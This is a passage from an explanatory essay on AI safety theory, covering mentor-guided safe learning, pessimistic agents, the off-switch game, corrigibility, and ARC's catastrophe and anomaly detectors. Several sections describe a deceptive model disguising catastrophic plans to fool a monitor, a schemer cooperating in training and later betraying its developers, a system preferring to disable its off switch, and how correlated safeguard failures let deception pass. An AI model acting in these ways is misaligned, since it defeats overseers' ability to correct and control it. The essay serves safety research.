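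Each mistake can add at most one in 1,000 to the risk. A standard learning algorithm chooses the planned actions and keeps mistakes rare, so the total risk stays small. The agent also asks a limited number of questions. If spots range from 0 to 10 mm, the mentor can confirm a plan for an unfamiliar size at most about 100 times for each action. The other questions come from wrong plans and from a few random checks that the learning algorithm needs.

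The guarantee gets much weaker as inputs gain dimensions. Over T steps with n-dimensional inputs, the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs asks on about 10 per cent of a million steps, and a run eight times as long halves the gap. With ten dimensions, it asks on about 72 per cent of the steps, and halving the gap takes a run about two million times as long.

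The guarantee also requires the mentor's way of acting to be simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without that condition, an agent in the worst case must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent might face 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action that gives no clue about the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 of the kinds and will be wrong about half the time. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

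*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents whose actions permanently change their situation. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. Some earlier guarantees measure only how well an agent does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in Hell can satisfy them. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place. They prove that the total reward the agent loses is at most T + 1 times the bound on its added risk. Since that bound shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step still falls to zero.

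They acknowledge that their algorithm has to measure distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. In their X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot are probably about equally dangerous. If the danger jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance that put the two far apart. Similarly, if changing one valve makes a chemical plant deadly, the designs before and after the change must count as very different.

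The measure of similarity must therefore do much of what the detector would have done. It is easier to build than C in one respect, because it doesn't have to determine which of two cases is dangerous. It can also safely exaggerate differences, though the agent will then ask more questions. But if it treats a dangerous case as familiar, the agent can miss the danger, just as a detector can.

The other limit is that the agent learns to be only about as safe and effective as its mentor. That is enough for an AI doctor that copies a good human doctor. But critics worry about plans that no person could have produced, and no person could serve as the mentor for those.

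An agent can also avoid catastrophe without a mentor if it has a safe fallback. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent declines to act on unfamiliar inputs and receives a reward of zero. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent still has to judge which inputs are familiar. If every input is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to start learning.

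### Agents that assume the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on pessimism instead of a measure of similarity. It assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95 per cent, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. If one plan would earn 0.9 under one model and 0 under another, while a second plan would earn 0.6 and 0.5, the agent chooses the second. It sometimes defers to a mentor, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always when every plan has a worst case of zero.

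Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that has not happened before. This holds even if the developers don't know how to describe the event and nobody can recognise it at the time.

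The proof uses a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, no evidence can favour the true model over its twin, so a pessimistic enough agent always keeps the twin among the models it considers. Under the twin model, causing the event has zero value, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

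The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(cw). Here w is the true model's initial probability, and c is the twin's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, developers need β to be at least 0.999999 to keep this chance below 1 per cent.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to doing without detection. At least one of the agent's models must be able to recognise the event, but nobody has to find that model, write it down or label any examples. But the harder the catastrophe is to describe, the more pessimistic the agent must be. Suppose the agent halves a model's initial probability for every extra binary digit needed to describe the model, and describing the event takes 100 digits. Then c is about 10⁻³⁰, and β must be within about 10⁻³³ of 1. An agent that pessimistic would take an enormous number of imaginary disasters seriously.

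The agent would also avoid good events that have never happened, because a model in which the first cure for malaria ends all reward is as hard to refute as one in which the first doomsday device does. The mentor could take the new step on the agent's behalf, but would then have to know that it is safe. If developers want the agent to take good new steps by itself and avoid bad ones, they need a way to tell them apart, which is what the detector is for.

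The agent can still outperform its mentor in a limited way. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything that the mentor would never do. Nobody can run the full version, because it would have to track far too many models.

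*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a newer agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a simply described catastrophic event first occurs. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down, which helps if there is still time to limit the damage. The safety guarantees assume that mentors never cause a bad event themselves, even when they inherit the results of another policy's actions. This is a demanding assumption, because a mentor may have no safe action left, like a pilot who takes over an aeroplane halfway through a steep dive. If the agent has already built a successor, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

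### Relying on corrigibility

Developers could also do without a detector if a corrigible system would know enough to avoid catastrophes anyway, as Shah first suggested under *Learning with catastrophes*. He thought stronger guarantees would be better, but that corrigibility alone might be enough if those proved too difficult or expensive. Nayebi gives a related reason to aim for corrigibility, that developers would not have to specify all of human values.

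Much of the theory starts from the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that a system unsure of its true objective has a reason not to disable its off switch, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad.

For example, suppose a system estimates that a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. Going ahead is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If a person can reliably stop the bad plans and allow the good ones, letting them decide is worth 9. But suppose the person wrongly stops a fifth of good plans and never notices a bad one. Letting them decide is then worth only 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so the system would do better by its own standards if it ignored them. If the person still stopped a fifth of good plans, they would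 have to catch more than 36 per cent of the bad ones for deferring to be better than going ahead.

In this game, the person at the switch is the detector. They don't have to be perfect, but the worse they are at recognising bad plans, the less reason the system has to defer to them. A capable system may also have other ways to get the information that the person's decision would provide. *The Veto Variable* notes that it might then prefer to disable the switch, gather that information itself, and then decide what to do.

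*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes the system already wants what the person wants, which is hard to achieve. It offers a construction that can make any goal corrigible. The resulting system would shut down when someone presses the button, would neither prevent nor cause the press, and would make sure that any new agents it creates behave the same way. The person's judgement would no longer have to be good enough to earn the system's deference, but the person would still have to know when to press the button. Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023 that a corrigible system should also keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help. If the system knows about a danger that its overseers can't see, checking that it has kept them informed is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

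Developers also have to get a corrigible goal into a trained system. Christiano has argued that training can do this by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* accepts that such training could plausibly make corrigibility stable, but says the open question is whether that corrigibility would carry over to situations unlike those in training. Wei Dai raised the same doubt in a reply to Shah. If corrigibility doesn't carry over, developers can't rely on it to prevent catastrophes in new situations.

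To guard against rare failures of corrigibility, developers would need to search for them and train them away, which would require a detector for actions that undermine human control. Such actions are a narrower target than all catastrophes, and some are much easier to recognise. Developers install the off switch themselves, so they can monitor it for tampering. It is much harder to recognise when a system has misled the people who decide whether to use the switch, because that requires finding out what information the system had but did not give them.

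## Whether the partial solutions combine

None of these methods makes a powerful system safe by itself, so developers would probably have to combine several. The simplest combination pairs a method for low-stakes decisions with one for catastrophes, following Christiano's division of the problem. The low-stakes half has a precise mathematical target, which also shows what the catastrophe half has to provide.

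### The low-stakes guarantee

Suppose an AI system makes T decisions in a row. Christiano defines the value of a decision as how well everything would turn out if the system made that decision and behaved as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference in value between any two options at any one step. Retraining takes time, so what developers learn from one decision can change the system only k decisions later. The target is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve. The O omits a constant factor, which the examples below take to be 1.

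For example, suppose a system answers a million customer complaints, each answer can gain or lose at most £1, and retraining takes effect after 100 answers. Then ρ is 1, k is 100 and √T is 1,000, so the system loses at most £100,000 compared with an aligned one, or 10p per answer. The total loss can keep growing with more answers, but the average shrinks. Over 100 million answers, the limit is £1 million, or 1p per answer.

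The argument for this target starts from the fact that the losses add up exactly. Suppose a future of aligned decisions would be worth 100. If the system's first decision lowers that to 98, even with aligned decisions afterwards, the loss is 2. If the second decision loses nothing and the third loses 1, the outcome is worth 97, and the total loss of 3 is the sum of the separate losses. Developers who could score decisions this way could train the system on the decisions it actually meets, without anticipating unusual ones. For well-behaved problems called convex, a standard theorem then keeps the total loss within a multiple of √T. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects a similar result, partly because any failure to find the best model should hold back aligned and unaligned models equally.

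One irreversible decision is enough to make the guarantee useless. Suppose a single wrong answer could bankrupt the company, which is worth £1 million. Then ρ is a million instead of 1, and the bound rises to £100 billion, far more than the company is worth. A longer run doesn't help, because if one mistake can eliminate all the system's later earnings, ρ grows along with T and the bound always exceeds the amount at stake.

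Christiano started with the low-stakes half partly because he had no comparable formulation of the half about catastrophes. He also thought a good objective would probably resemble a good specification for adversarial training, so work on the objective would change how researchers approached rare failures. He expected a good objective to require something like knowing what the model knows, which should help with a treacherous model because such a model in some sense knows about the problem. Finally, he thought anyone who got stuck on the low-stakes half would probably have got stuck on the full problem too.

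These reasons partly support the critics. If a good objective and a good detector C require the same knowledge, then solving the low-stakes half provides much of what is needed to build C, and anyone who can't solve that half probably can't build C either.

In a discussion of the proposal, Shah and Christiano agreed that the low-stakes assumption is attractive because it describes the world in which the system operates. Researchers can't exploit it unfairly, since a training method that raises the stakes breaks the assumption. Assuming that C exists is riskier because C is a tool that somebody has to build, and a method could work with an imaginary C but fail with any C that people can make.

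### Where the two halves meet

The two halves combine only if C catches every decision that could do more harm than the low-stakes half can tolerate. Suppose eight billion lives are at stake, the system makes a million decisions, and retraining takes effect after 100. To guarantee losing no more than 1 per cent of those lives, developers would have to keep ρk√T at or below 80 million, so ρ could be at most 800. C would therefore have to catch any decision that could kill more than 800 people.

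If C flagged only threats to humanity as a whole, it would not flag a decision that could kill 50,000 people, and the stakes would be too high for the low-stakes guarantee to cover it. Developers could retrain faster to narrow the gap. With k at 1, the low-stakes half could handle decisions that kill up to 80,000 people. Developers could also lower C's threshold, but then C would have more borderline cases to classify. The bound is a worst case, so real losses might be much smaller. Still, a strict definition of catastrophe makes C easier to specify partly because it leaves more decisions to the low-stakes half.

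### Adding an anomaly detector

In the catastrophe half of the problem, the Alignment Research Center hopes to combine the catastrophe detector C with the anomaly detector A, which fires when an unusual reason keeps C from firing. It would then train the model M on max{C, A}.

| What M proposes | C | A | max{C, A} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless plan of a familiar kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | No penalty, correctly |
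| A catastrophic plan that C recognises | 1 | 0 | 1 | Penalty, correctly |
| A catastrophic plan that M disguises on purpose | 0 | 1 | 1 | Penalty, if A works |
| A catastrophic plan that looks harmless by accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | No penalty, wrongly |

As an example of the last case, suppose M designs a coolant that will poison groundwater decades later, and nothing in M or C represents that fact. C approves the design for the same reason it approves good ones, which is that the design passes every check C can make, so A has nothing unusual to detect.

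ARC's requirement that M can fool C only deliberately would remove the last case. But C would then have to recognise every catastrophe that M doesn't try to hide, including kinds nobody has imagined. A makes detection easier only for deliberate deception, which is ARC's main worry.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains what an unusual reason would be. A would look for unusual processing inside the model, whereas most anomaly detectors look for unusual inputs. A familiar request could therefore trigger A, and a strange one might not. Researchers would start from examples that C doesn't flag and explain why it doesn't flag them. The explanation might contain many separate reasons, each responsible for some share of the examples. Researchers would also choose a number ε larger than the share of examples in which C missed something bad.

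Suppose plans pass C for four reasons, which account for 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 per cent of the examples, and ε is 1 per cent. Without the rarest reason, the explanation still covers 99.5 per cent of them. That reason could therefore be a way of fooling C, and A fires on any plan that passes only because of it. Removing any other reason would leave more than 1 per cent unexplained, so A accepts plans that pass for any of the other three reasons.

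This fails if M had already fooled C in more than 1 per cent of the examples. Developers can't measure that share by counting C's alarms, because C raised none in these cases. They would need another reason to believe that the examples are clean, perhaps that M was still too weak to deceive anyone when it produced them. If ε is too large, A also flags harmless reasons that happen to be rare. In an extreme example from ARC, a billion equally common reasons each account for a billionth of the cases, and if ε is one in a billion, A can't distinguish any of them from tampering.

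### New solutions and old tricks

A good idea could trigger a false alarm if it is as unusual as a deception. In ARC's example of a system that guards a diamond, suppose nobody tries to steal it in the training examples. In use, a thief arrives and the system stops him with a clever defence. The diamond appears safe for a reason that never came up in training, so A might fire just as it would if the thief had faked the camera picture. Matolcsi suspects that this would happen constantly, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected it only in more outlandish cases. He isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm for A whose false alarms they could count.

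ARC suggested comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The two readings normally agree because the diamond is there, whether nobody tried to steal it or a defence stopped the thief. When a thief fakes both readings, the diamond's presence no longer explains why they agree. A detector could therefore check whether the readings still agree because of their usual common cause.

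A later proposal relies on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. Researchers would delete half the steps of a plan and predict the result. If the plan was honest, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras still agree with each other. If the plan was to tamper, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and could be useful in some cases, but he has found gaps in it. If the system hires people to do the tampering, deleting part of its own plan may never produce conflicting camera images. And if a thief is attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest defence leaves some cameras unprotected, so the honest plan looks like tampering.

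ARC also needs A to flag betrayal by a deceptive model as unusual. It hopes that a change in the model's strategy would show up as a different mechanism, even if the same parts of the network are involved. Matolcsi objects that a schemer may cooperate in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. If A defines reasons that broadly, it misses the betrayal, but a narrow definition makes it flag anything new.

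So the third case in the table has no working method. Winer, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thinks anomaly detection, if it worked, would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers never intended. But in 2026 he wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and that he didn't think anyone else at ARC could explain it either. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it. If developers leave it out, they need another way to stop M from fooling C, such as giving C every fact that M learns in training.

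Researchers outside ARC have also worked on the problem. *MAD Agenda*, by awestover, sets out to propose concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), tested practical detectors that use a model's internal features. None worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but aren't yet good enough when they are high. Developers need detection most in high-stakes settings.

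### Parts that all have to work

ARC has published a diagram of its research in which arrows run from each subproblem to the larger problems it should help solve. For some of the larger problems, researchers have to solve every subproblem that leads to them, and for others any one is enough.

Winer describes a pipeline with four essential ingredients: an estimator, tools for finding structure in M as it trains, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a standard such as C to align M to. If each independently had a 60 per cent chance of success, the whole pipeline would have a 13 per cent chance. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance, while he put it at about zero.

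Either estimation or anomaly detection might expose a deceptive model even if the other never works. But ARC's versions of both rely on the same unproven method of explaining networks, which ARC calls heuristic explanation. Its main approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) also relies on this method.

Suppose estimation and anomaly detection each have a 40 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one works and a 16 per cent chance that both do. Now suppose that both need heuristic explanation, which has a 50 per cent chance of working, and that if it works, each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. Each still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 48 per cent and the chance that both work rises to 32 per cent. Sharing a method therefore makes a plan more likely to succeed if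 it needs both parts, and less likely if either part is enough.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has a background in mathematics, objected that much of ARC's diagram depends on heuristic explanation, which has little beyond vague arguments to support it. Hilton said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began the work, and he did not think he had fully answered it. But he argued that safety methods based on experiments could also fail together, because they may depend on facts about current systems that later stop being true. If so, ARC's work may be valuable as a different kind of bet, even though its own parts would tend to fail together.

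### Multiplying failure rates

Dependence also affects how much protection several imperfect safeguards provide together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If one failure always means that the others fail too, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the safeguards add no protection beyond the first.

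Even a small overlap between failures matters a great deal. If there is a 1 per cent chance of some condition that defeats all ten safeguards at once, the chance of total failure is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures. Improving the individual safeguards would hardly change it unless the improvements dealt with the shared condition.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged that all but one technique could fail if models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways, and that the techniques that are easy to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. They call the analysis exploratory. It leaves out monitoring, so it doesn't cover a filter built from C, but the same reasoning applies to C and A.

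Suppose C misses one in ten deceptive plans and A misses one in a hundred. If their errors are independent, one deceptive plan in a thousand gets past both. But the plans that get past C are the ones M disguised best, so they may be harder for A to detect too. If A misses half of them, one deceptive plan in 20 gets past both, which is 50 times as many.

A single bad explanation could defeat several safeguards at once. People who have no idea where a shop's food comes from still expect to find it on the shelves, because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there. Matolcsi worries that an explanation of an AI system might take the same shortcut. The explanation might be that M's plans pass C because M is very good at producing plans that pass C, which is equally true of honest and deceptive plans. In that case A would not fire on a deceptive plan, the estimator would predict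 very few alarms, and a method for ELK built on the same explanation could report that nothing was wrong. Explanations can't avoid all such shortcuts, because many events depend on people or machines pursuing goals. Matolcsi never learned which shortcuts ARC would allow.

The Alignment Research Center faces a similar problem inside the estimator. As Winer points out, a single neuron can't be deceptive, but checking a network one neuron at a time would still miss deception, which depends on how the neurons interact. He wants to divide the model into pieces that are simple and also can't "conspire", for example by building the estimate from terms that researchers have no reason to think are correlated. Developers could look for the same property in their safeguards. They might keep one form of monitoring that doesn't use heuristic explanation, even if it is less accurate than A, because its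 mistakes would be less likely to coincide with those of the other safeguards.

### Harm without a catastrophic step

Some disasters might not include any action that C should flag. In Christiano's example of a world full of safeguards, things deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Suppose each of a thousand actions removes 0.1 per cent of people's remaining ability to correct AI systems. No single action does large-scale harm, but together they leave only about 37 per cent of the original ability.

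Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes accumulative risks of this sort from decisive ones, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until an event such as a financial panic or a war, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. If no AI system caused that event, C would have no action to flag even then.

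*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and when people lose influence over one institution, they can lose influence over the others faster.

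Developers could make C judge long histories instead of single actions, as the analyst in Christiano's 2016 proposal judges whole transcripts. This might work for one system whose actions together produce something visible. It would work less well if the thousand steps came from systems at hundreds of companies, because no single transcript would contain them all.

Defenders can reply that these are failures of oversight over time, and so belong to the low-stakes half. The formal definition supports this reply. A decision's value includes all its later effects, so an action that does a thousandth of the damage should receive a thousandth of the blame, and training should discourage it. The definition also covers two actions that are harmful only in combination. It values each decision as if all later behaviour were aligned, so the first action is assigned none of the loss and the second all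 of it.

The reply assigns the problem to the correct half, but makes that half much harder. Nobody can calculate a value that depends on effects decades away, and Christiano accepts that developers would have to settle for doing well according to the best expectations available at the time. If the objective overlooks a tiny harm in each action, it will still overlook that harm over a thousand actions, however often developers retrain the system.

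The low-stakes guarantee also assumes that developers keep the ability to retrain, which slow deterioration can take away. If the delay grew from 100 decisions to 10,000, the bound would become a hundred times larger. If a country depended on its AI systems so heavily that nobody could safely interrupt or change them, there would be no bound. The setting would have become high-stakes without any single action that C should have caught.

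Gradual disempowerment might happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. A company that replaces its staff with AI gets what it wanted, and its competitors may have to do the same. Both halves of Christiano's division concern whether a system serves the people responsible for it, so solving both would not prevent harm from competition among those people.
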